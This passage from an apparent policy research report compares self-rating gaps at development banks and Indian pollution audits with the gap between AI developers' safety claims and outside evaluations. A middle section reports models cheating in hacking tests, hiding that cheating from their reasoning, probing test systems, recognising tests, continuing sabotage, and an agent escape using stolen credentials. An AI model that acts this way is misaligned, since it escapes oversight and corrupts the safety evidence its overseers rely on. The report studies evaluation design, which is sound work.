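The gap can also grow when people rely on the official figure. Under Europe's previous laboratory test, the gap rose from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. In 2009, the European Union adopted emission limits that applied to the laboratory figure. A more realistic test, introduced in 2017, roughly halved the gap, which has since begun to widen again. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the real emissions of new cars with combustion engines fell by 1% between 2018 and 2023, while the official figures fell by 16%. If laws or company policies come to depend on particular AI safety tests, scores on those tests may improve much faster than safety does.

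No single correction would suit every car maker. Among makers with enough data, the gap for petrol cars ranged from 10% to 32%. AI companies may differ as much, but no dataset exists to check this. The European Environment Agency has processed road readings from 9 million cars, while there are at most a few hundred comparisons of AI developers' results with outsiders' results, and nearly all of them cover benchmark scores.

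### Would the gap in AI be larger or smaller than at a bank?

There are good reasons to expect more inflation in AI developers' safety results than in development banks' project ratings. A project manager whose road gets a poor rating may be embarrassed, but an AI company that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a product or pay for stricter precautions while its rivals carry on. Bank staff must also use criteria set by the bank, and at ADB evaluators check every completion report. An AI developer can choose the tests and often decides whether anyone reviews the results.

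Outside evaluators also depend on the companies they are supposed to check. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, adding that evaluators therefore have to "stay on their good side". Some testers said they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. Many share a single connection with usage limits.

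Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A hurried tester with weak tests will miss problems, which makes the measured gap smaller even though the developer's claims are no more accurate.

However, developers' safety results may be less inflated than banks' project ratings because anyone with access to a model can repeat a test. Thousands of people can use a public model within hours of its release, and rivals have the skill and motive to expose a false score. Development banks don't repeat each other's projects to check their ratings. Much of the gap between banks' own ratings and independent ones also comes from missing evidence, which matters less when outsiders can rerun the test.

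The arguments for a smaller gap are convincing for benchmark scores on public models, and the small differences that Epoch AI measured support them. They are much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a rival can usually test only the public version with its safeguards on, and can't see what the developer's staff found with them off. For an overall judgement, outsiders may have no test to repeat, because much of the evidence is confidential and the question is how likely a catastrophe is. The table's ranges therefore get wider, and the stated confidence lower, as results depend less on scores and more on judgement.

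### When the model misleads both testers

A bank's evaluator can repeat a mistake in the project team's file. An outside evaluator of an AI model can make the same error as the developer even without using the developer's records, because the model itself can behave differently under test. It may cheat, which makes it look more capable than it is, or recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would.

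AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) shows that cheating is hard to catch. The institute had a language model monitor the tested models' reasoning and actions in each hacking exercise. Some models searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the test software for the solution. The published cheating rates are minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

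The models' written reasoning was no more dependable than their answers afterwards, and they often left the cheating out of it. In some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Once, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside service, setting off a security alert.

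AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected those results. A developer or outsider who checks less carefully could report an inflated score, and if both check less carefully, their scores might agree. Overestimating a dangerous ability would at least err on the side of caution. Inflation would be more serious in safety research, because a model could appear to have solved a problem it had only found a way around, possibly without anyone noticing.

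Test recognition is the greater worry for claims about a model's behaviour. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour tests with tools that read the model's internal activity, and had a judge score each transcript for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The signs were clear in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

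A simple calculation gives an idea of what could be at stake. Let m be the rate of misconduct across all transcripts and a the share in which the model recognises the test. If recognition suppresses all misconduct and the tests are otherwise alike, the rate when the model doesn't recognise a test is:

m / (1 − a)

With a measured rate of 1% and recognition in 43% of transcripts, the rate without recognition would be about 1.8%. With recognition in 90% of transcripts and the same measured rate, the rate without recognition would be 10%. A developer and an outsider running similar tests would both report 1%, so the gap between them would be zero.

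More testing doesn't necessarily catch more problems. Suppose a developer's test and an outsider's test each have a 50% chance of missing a hidden problem. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it is 25%. But if they always fail together because the model recognises both tests, the chance is still 50%.

The same issue arises within a single risk assessment. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered. It gave four arguments, each presented as showing at most that such misalignment was "unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if their errors are independent. But one argument relied on tests of the current models and another on experience with earlier models, and both could be weaker if models recognized tests without anyone noticing. The report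 lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this part of the report for METR, called their review "relatively lightweight" and did not test for the problem themselves.

Government testers have the same difficulty. In one set of tests, AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. When a test began with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute urged caution partly because models increasingly recognize tests. Opus 4.7's result may therefore reflect better behavior or a better ability to spot the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this uncertainty will grow, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they know they are being tested.

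A model that thinks it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Mythos 5 might have behaved better in the July incident if it had believed its targets were real. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence of a problem, even when the model reasons that the people involved are simulated.

Testers may also be losing some of their ways of noticing these errors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that help monitors catch misconduct are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they had expected. If that continues, developers and outsiders could agree more often while both became less accurate.

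## Which institutional designs have narrowed the gap?

The strongest evidence is for reforms that stop the people being assessed from choosing and paying their assessors. In a randomised trial in India, one such reform cut false reports by 80%. The best example from a development bank is IDB Invest, the Inter-American Development Bank's private-sector arm, where the gap fell from 21 points to 3 in one year, mainly because managers lowered their own ratings. Reviewing every project and grading the quality of self-evaluations don't seem to be enough by themselves. A gap can also close because evaluators move towards managers' ratings, which may explain part of IDB's recent progress on public-sector projects.

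### Who picks and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, India, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator for two years to test an alternative, randomly assigning 473 plants to either the old system or the new one.

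For the other group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee covered the cost of a proper audit. Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust. A second team tested the same chimneys again and found that 59% of plants did. This 52-point gap is larger than any yearly gap at ADB or IDB, and it is a better measure of inflation because it comes from new measurements rather than a second reading of a file.

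Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and were more truthful in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the heaviest polluters.

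The trial can't show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The Australian reform and the research on UN evaluations both suggest that who commissions an assessment matters, but neither involved repeat measurements or pay for accuracy. The package also depended on a quantity that a second team could measure soon afterwards and on a regulator with the power to punish plants. Nobody can check in the same way whether a road will "likely" last. A second team can rerun some AI tests, much as it could repeat the chimney measurements.

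### How IDB Invest closed its gap

IDB Invest lends mainly to companies and banks in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its rating gap closed almost entirely between 2018 and 2019, according to yearly reports by OVE, the Inter-American Development Bank's evaluation office. These reports review IDB Invest's self-evaluations, which are called expanded supervision reports. The 2018 figures below come from *OVE's Review of 2017 Project Completion Reports and Expanded Supervision Reports* (2019), and the 2019 figures come from the next report in the series, *OVE's Review of Project Completion Reports (PCRs) and Expanded Supervision Reports (XSRs)* (2019).

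| Year | IDB Invest managers' success rate | IDB Invest evaluators' success rate | IDB Invest gap (points) | IDB Invest reports of good quality | Public-sector gap (points) | Public-sector reports of good quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 79% | 58% | 21 | 58% | – | 43% |
| 2019 | 46% | 43% | 3 | 89% | 16 | 69% |
| 2020 | 61% | 58% | 3 | 92% | about 16 | – |
| 2021 | up to 66% | 61% | up to 5 | over 80% | about 21 | 66% |
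| 2024 | 71% | 69% | 2 | 100% | 33 | 51% |
| 2025 | 69% | 68% | 1 | 100% | 19 | 55% |

"Good quality" means that the evaluators gave the self-evaluation one of the top two of four grades. The years are when the validations took place, and each year covers different projects. The number of IDB Invest projects ranged from 35 to 59, so a difference of a few points between years means little, but a lasting fall of 18 points is unlikely to be chance.

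In 2018, IDB Invest's managers passed 34 of 43 projects and the evaluators passed 25. In 2019, the managers passed 16 of 35 and the evaluators passed 15.

Better rules were probably part of the reason. The IDB group began rating private-sector projects against their stated objectives in 2015, and IDB Invest and the evaluators agreed on revised guidelines in 2017. One revision concerned loans to banks, which made up most of the projects. Many of these loans aimed to finance a certain number of small firms, and the bank could meet that objective by supplying a list of firms, including some it might have lent to anyway. Under the new guidelines, managers and evaluators check whether the bank's total lending to small firms has grown. This leaves less to judgement, because both sides can take the figure from the bank's accounts.

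But IDB Invest was already using the revised guidelines in 2018, when the gap was 21 points. By 2019 its staff had also received a year of detailed corrections. In 2018 the evaluators found flaws in the financial calculations of seven of the 16 reports on companies and infrastructure, and their own calculations gave noticeably different results. After discussing the evidence, IDB Invest accepted all but three of the evaluators' final ratings. It also trained its staff in the guidelines, and the share of good-quality reports rose from 58% to 89%.

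The evaluators had recommended joint training in financial analysis and extra guidance notes, but these are less likely to explain why the gap closed, because neither was fully in place at the time. The evaluators suggest that it closed because the two sides had worked with shared standards for longer. They had been validating the private-sector arm's reports since 2001, whereas their first full validation of public-sector reports under the current approach was in 2017.

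IDB Invest's monitoring may have helped to keep the gap small. Since 2016 it has used a system called DELTA to track whether projects are achieving their intended results. DELTA keeps a warning in place until the problem is solved. In the 2024 validation cycle, 19 of the 43 projects with a DELTA status had an unresolved warning at their last check. A manager would find it awkward to claim success for a project that the company's own system had flagged. Public-sector managers get less warning because their system concentrates on schedule, cost and spending. IDB found that that system had never flagged many of the projects that later failed. Although DELTA revealed problems, IDB Invest usually didn't manage to fix them during the project.

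Missing projects may also partly explain the small gaps. In 2021 IDB Invest found 11 projects that it should have evaluated in earlier years, and it identified another 12 too late for that year's cycle. *OVE's Review of Project Completion Reports and Expanded Supervision Reports* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2021) reports that the evaluators asked for permanent access to the database that shows which projects are due for evaluation. Nobody knows whether including these projects would have widened the gap.

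### The same evaluators, a different result

IDB's public-sector projects have the same evaluation office, the same six-point scale and nearly the same criteria, but their gap never closed. In 2019 the evaluators could compare ratings for only 54 of 64 projects, because the other teams had used older guidelines. The gap was 16 points, which the evaluators found unsurprising because teams were applying the new guidelines for the first time and training had only just picked up. The gap then widened even though teams had more time to practice, averaging 22 points in 2021–2023 and reaching 33 in 2024.

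Public-sector results are often harder to measure than IDB Invest's, many of which appear in a client's accounts. A public-sector team may need to show that a programme reduced crime or improved schools. These teams also work with more kinds of loan, and the guidelines don't cover all of them well.

In El Salvador and the Dominican Republic, for example, IDB planned pairs of loans to support government reforms during the pandemic, but the second loan never happened in either country. The guidelines didn't explain how to rate the relevance of an incomplete programme. After considering several approaches, the evaluators gave El Salvador's loan the lower rating because its reforms depended on measures planned for the second loan, whereas the Dominican government had continued its reforms without one. The distinction seems fair, but a project team could hardly have worked it out from the guidelines.

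The type of project can't be the whole explanation. Some public-sector loans are credit lines that pass through financial institutions, much like IDB Invest's loans to banks. In 2025 the evaluators graded all six self-evaluations of these credit lines poor or fair, and all 59 IDB Invest reports good or excellent. IDB attributes the low grades partly to complicated guidelines and partly to timing, because it had approved four of the credit lines before the relevant guidance came out. Still, the contrast suggests that how staff prepare their reports matters as well as what they have to measure.

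### Meetings on disputed ratings

In 2025, the public-sector evaluators dropped a separate consistency check that had sent drafts back and forth between reviewers. The evaluation director began chairing a meeting of the validators and peer reviewers, sometimes with an outside expert, for every project on which the evaluators and managers disagreed. Where possible, each meeting covered all the disputed projects of one type, such as credit lines, so that the evaluators could treat similar cases alike. The evaluators then asked managers for any information still missing.

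These steps reduced disagreements from 29 of the 76 projects to 14. If the managers had passed all 29, the evaluators' first ratings gave a success rate of 43% and a gap of 38 points, wider than the year before. The comparison isn't exact, because evaluators in earlier years also considered comments before settling their ratings. Still, without the meetings and extra information, there might have been no improvement in 2025.

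New evidence made a difference for some credit lines. All six self-evaluations, which covered seven credit lines, had left out important indicators that the teams supplied when the evaluators asked. Five of the seven then received a positive rating. The evaluators still graded the quality of the reports as originally submitted. This was a sensible precaution because it allowed the projects to be rated fairly without giving teams credit for incomplete reports.

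The procedure's weakness is that it re-examines only disputed projects. Because nearly all disputes involve projects that managers passed and evaluators failed, the meetings can raise the share of projects that evaluators rate successful but can hardly lower it. Anthropic's staff survey had the same flaw when the company followed up only with employees who had given worrying answers.

Suppose that managers pass 82 of 100 projects, rightly fail the other 18, and that the evaluators at first pass 52. The evaluators have wrongly failed ten good projects and wrongly passed five bad ones, so 57 really succeeded. (These numbers are invented.) If the meetings correct every mistake among the disputed projects, the result is:

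| | Evaluators' successes | True successes | Evaluators' error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meetings | 52 | 57 | −5 | 30 |
| After the meetings | 62 | 57 | +5 | 20 |

The evaluators have made fewer mistakes on individual projects, but the success rate they report is no more accurate, having gone from five points too low to five points too high. To avoid this overestimate, they would also have to re-examine some of the projects that both sides had passed.

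The evaluators said they wanted to reduce the disagreements as well as understand them. That creates a risk, because the easiest way for evaluators to reduce disagreement is to raise their own ratings.

### Full coverage, report grades and openness

Reviewing every project prevents managers from choosing which ones evaluators see, but it doesn't seem to make the managers' ratings more accurate. ADB's gap widened even as its evaluators doubled the number of reports they validated each year.

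Publishing grades for the quality of self-evaluations also has a mixed record. Grades rose quickly at IDB Invest while its rating gap was closing, but on the public-sector side the share of reports graded good fell from 69% in 2019 to 51% in 2024, although the same office graded both. Public-sector managers then began a plan to improve their reports through stricter checks before submission, more explanation of missed targets and more training. The share of good reports rose to 55% in 2025, too small an increase to show that the plan was working. Of the 34 reports with low grades that year, 31 had problems with completeness or candour.

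Disagreements over ratings weren't recorded before the World Bank reformed its completion reports in 1994, so they can't be compared before and after the reform. The reform doesn't seem to have made them rare, since evaluators were still lowering about a third of ratings two decades later.

Transparency may improve projects if officials can't easily evade it. *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?* (Honig, Lall and Parks, 2022) studied about 20,000 aid projects by 12 donor agencies in 183 countries. Many of these agencies had adopted policies that let outsiders request internal documents. Projects did better under these policies if an independent body could hear appeals against refused requests, but otherwise the policies made no difference.

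Their explanation is that officials tend to refuse the requests most likely to expose poor performance, and appeals make such refusals harder. They also found signs that staff changed their behaviour because they expected appeals, and that the benefit was greater where other project oversight was weak. The study is observational, so agencies that accepted independent appeals may have been improving for other reasons. It also measures success by project ratings instead of comparing managers' ratings with evaluators', so it can't show whether openness narrows the gap.

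The gap is smaller for IDB Invest's projects than for the IDB's public-sector projects, even though the bank publishes the evaluators' notes on each public-sector project and keeps the notes on IDB Invest's projects confidential. A small gap therefore doesn't require publication, but confidentiality makes IDB Invest's ratings harder for outsiders to check.

### Honest agreement or giving way?

Managers and evaluators may end up closer together because managers have become more candid, because evaluators have learned something new, or because evaluators have stopped resisting. A first test is to see whose ratings moved:

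Change in gap = change in managers' success rate − change in evaluators' success rate

| Period | Managers' success rate (points) | Evaluators' success rate (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDB Invest, 2018 to 2019 | −33 | −15 | −18 |
| IDB public sector, 2024 to 2025 | +2 | +16 | −14 |
| IDB Invest, 2018 to 2025 | −10 | +10 | −20 |

The public-sector row uses the 80% that IDB gave as the managers' share in its 2024 report.

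In the first row, both sides lowered their ratings, which suggests that the 2019 projects were weaker, but the managers lowered theirs much further. If the gap had narrowed because evaluators were giving in to managers, the evaluators' ratings would have risen. The evaluators did change three projects from failures to successes in 2019, after IDB Invest's teams sent extra information or clarifications on 13 projects. Without those changes, the gap would have been 11 points, still only about half the previous year's.

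The public-sector row shows the reverse, because the entire reduction came from the evaluators' higher ratings. Better projects may explain some of that rise, but they can't explain the changes between March and May, because the evaluators were rating the same 76 projects. In those two months, the evaluators either learned something new or gave in.

In the third row, managers had made nearly all of the adjustment by 2019. Both success rates then rose together, so comparing only the start and end of the period gives the misleading impression that managers and evaluators met halfway. Projects may have improved after 2019, since those that IDB Invest approved after the group merged its private-sector units in 2016 have done better than earlier ones. Both sides may also have become more lenient, and the gap would look the same in either case.

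Another test is how many failures managers admit before evaluators find them. IDB Invest's managers admitted nine of 18 failures in 2018 and 19 of 20 in 2019. Public-sector managers admitted at most 12 of 32 in 2024 and 14 of 28 in 2025. The public-sector proportion rose mainly because evaluators counted fewer failures. Managers rated 20% of their projects unsuccessful in 2024 and 18% in 2025, so they weren't admitting failure more often.

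Evaluators who had given way would also be reluctant to deliver other bad news. But in the Inter-American Development Bank's *OVE's Review of Project Completion Reports (PCRs) and Expanded Supervision Reports (XSRs)* (2020), the bank's evaluators gave only two of 36 IDB Invest projects a positive rating for the quality of IDB Invest's own work. They also changed 14 overall ratings, lowering 13, though most of these changes didn't turn a success into a failure. These results suggest that the evaluators weren't avoiding conflict. The evidence has since become less clear because every IDB Invest report has received a good grade for three years in a row, so the grades now provide little information.

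The best test for the disputed public-sector ratings would be whether each change followed from new evidence. The credit lines can account for at most five of the 15 settled disputes. An outsider could sort the rest into new facts, corrected mistakes and changes of mind, using the annex in IDB's 2025 report on the reasons for the changes. A large share of unexplained changes of mind would suggest that the evaluators had given way.

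None of these tests would detect an error in the rules that both sides follow. Until the 2021 cycle, IDB Invest's guidelines measured a result as a percentage of its target and ignored the starting point. If a bank had $100 million in loans to small firms and a target of $120 million, a fall to $98 million would count as 82% of the target. That clears the usual 80% threshold, so managers and evaluators could both call the result a success even though lending had shrunk. Measured from the starting point, progress would be −10%. The evaluators noticed the flaw and recommended a correction.

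The next public-sector cycles should make it easier to tell whether teams are learning what evidence they need or evaluators are giving way to them. If teams are learning, evaluators should disagree with fewer than 38% of ratings in the first round, and more than 55% of reports should be of good quality. If evaluators are giving way, the first-round disagreements will continue and only the final gap will shrink.

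However, IDB could lose this evidence because it plans to have validators interview team leaders at the start and contact managers throughout. Those conversations should prevent misunderstandings, but they could also settle disputes before anyone has recorded them. To preserve the evidence, validators would need to write down a provisional rating before the first conversation. To find errors that both sides share, the bank could follow the Gujarat example and send a separate team, unaware of either rating, to remeasure the results of a random sample of projects.

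## How far do outside checks on AI developers have these features?

Outside evaluators can see more of what happens inside some AI companies than they could a year ago. But developers still choose most of these evaluators, decide how much access they get, and can often have material removed from their reports. No arrangement covers every release or rates models on a shared scale, and nobody routinely repeats the evaluators' measurements the way a second team did in Gujarat.

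### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They include independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The six companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

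A developer that hires its own auditor can also replace it. Plants in Gujarat had the same power over their auditors before the trial, and most of the auditors' reassuring reports were false. AI auditors may worry more about their reputations, but the developer is still their client, even if it has to hire them by a deadline.

Governments fund institutes such as AISI and CAISI, while most other evaluators rely on philanthropy and fees from developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, discloses in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment for its assessment inside OpenAI, but that OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. The two organisations plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce still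 has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Transluce is one of four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The others are METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

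### What evaluators can see

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared developers' arrangements for outside checks in November 2025. The models it covered are now old, but no later comparison covers as many companies on the same points. "Helpful-only" describes a version of a model that has no filters and has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

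| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Deepest access reported | Longest access before release | Can evaluators publish freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Pre-release versions | Not given | No, the company reviews first |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only | 2–3 weeks | Only about their own tests of the released model |
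| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Safety filters off | 3–5 weeks | Not given; Google's staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | Helpful-only | Over 5 weeks | No, the company reviews first |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government-affiliated academy | Helpful-only | Not given | Yes, after release |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | – | – | – |

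Much of this information comes from companies' answers to a survey, so the table is partly a self-evaluation. For example, xAI reported the longest access, but without the evaluators' names, nobody can ask them whether the access was enough.

OpenAI's new programme gives outside assessors deeper access. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, with access to training data, monitoring records and unreleased models. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models and can read their unedited reasoning. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it asked for but could not examine.

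This is still less than OpenAI promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of the promise.

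### What evaluators can publish

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because such models may be more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see them.

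Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

These conversations, like a World Bank validator's interviews, are useful only if staff feel free to talk. That is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 matters for outside checks.

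The dispute over the dismissals involved METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security breach. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Kelvin Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals.

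OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material in his work with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

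Outsiders cannot judge these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. But even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, because they may not know exactly what they are allowed to share. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement.

### Coverage, scales and checks on the checkers

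ADB and IDB validate every completion report, whereas AI developers decide which models to submit for testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, and the Future of Life Institute's comparison mentions no outside tests for three of its eight models. Brundage and colleagues write that developers often change a model or its safeguards after testing without giving evaluators a chance to retest.

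Testing every public release would still leave gaps, because developers also run internal models, versions for particular customers and early versions for partners. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the flagship model and still mislead people about the company if the company also runs a riskier system. A bank project has clearer boundaries, so full coverage is easier to define.

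AI evaluators also have no standard rating scale like the banks' four-point and six-point scales. METR grades its agreement with individual claims, but other evaluators don't use the same grades. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the main US developers, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* mentions another requirement, that evaluators publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find. These rules are useful, but evaluators wrote them for themselves, and an evaluator can follow them and still get a measurement wrong.

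The summary of an opinion piece by Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish poor work. Congress created that board after accounting scandals such as the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron had paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting, so the auditor stood to lose a lot of money by upsetting Enron.

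### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to state how much confidence they justify. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions and limited internal information | Glaring gaps, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that need better elicitation | $300,000–600,000 |
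| AAL-2 | Months | Partial view of model internals, training logs and staff interviews | Careless practices and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
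| AAL-4 | Continuous | The above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

They consider the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, when they wrote, AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

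The levels describe how thorough an audit is, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude with considerable confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels therefore wouldn't give AI evaluation the shared scale it lacks, but they would help readers avoid treating a three-week test and a four-month investigation as equal evidence.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. By their description, METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research and Apollo's current work at OpenAI look closer to AAL-2 in length and access. But both are narrower than a full AAL-2 audit, which would also cover the company's wider safety practices.

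One weakness of the scheme is that it lets companies pay for their own audits at levels below AAL-3. The Gujarat trial suggests requiring independent payment much earlier, since this takes a fund and some rules rather than new technology. Brundage and colleagues agreed that the change was urgent and wanted progress by the end of 2026. They listed insurers, regulators and an industry levy as possible sources of funding, but didn't choose among them because there was so little evidence on which works best.

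### Checking the developer's work or starting again

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three roles for outsiders that a developer might call "external testing" in a system card. In "confirmation", outsiders check the developer's own work. They may re-run its tests or examine whether a test measures the right thing or the evidence supports the conclusion. In "robustness" testing, they use their own methods, including attempts to break safeguards. In "supplementation", they provide expertise for the developer's internal assessment.

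These jobs catch different mistakes. Suppose a developer asks a model questions about pathogens and concludes from the low score that the model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. Re-running the test would reveal a scoring error. A review of the method might show that the questions test textbook knowledge instead of the skills a weapon-maker lacks. An outsider with a separate test might discover that the model has those skills. A biologist who helped the developer write the original questions would have improved the self-evaluation without independently checking it.

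Google DeepMind's arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The outside testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Readers could see only Google's account of the testers' work.

The Forum says that assessors who re-run a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of evaluators' limited time, but it can't show how accurate the developer's results are in general, because the results they check aren't a random sample.

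### OpenAI's advice on measurement

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to begin by stating what their test is meant to show. For a claim about the most a model can do, it recommends the strongest realistic set-up. Comparisons of models need the same tasks, scoring and budget for each model, and tests of safeguards should imitate the strongest attacker the claim covers.

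The playbook also lists ways a score can mislead. A model may cheat, refuse the task, deliberately do badly, or have been exposed to the answers beforehand, and some tasks are impossible because of a missing file or a faulty scoring rule. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once its reviewers excluded successes that involved cheating.

A test can also stop too early. In AISI's hacking exercises, raising the limit on how much text a model could process, from 10 million tokens (word fragments) to 100 million, improved performance by up to 59%. The models were still improving at the higher limit, so even that result understated what they could do.

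Much of this advice would make it easier to interpret differences between developers' and outsiders' results. OpenAI's request that capability evaluations of its models include a run with Codex, its own coding agent, is more debatable. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest this should prevent some underestimates, but evaluators who used only OpenAI's software could share its blind spots.

The playbook covers how to measure, not who selects or pays the evaluator. In September OpenAI added principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports four priority areas and seven principles. Time for repairs can protect the public, especially when a report describes a way past a safeguard. But if the report gives results only for the repaired system, readers will underestimate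 how far the developer's original claim was from the truth. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the results from before and after the repair once it is in place.

### What the law requires

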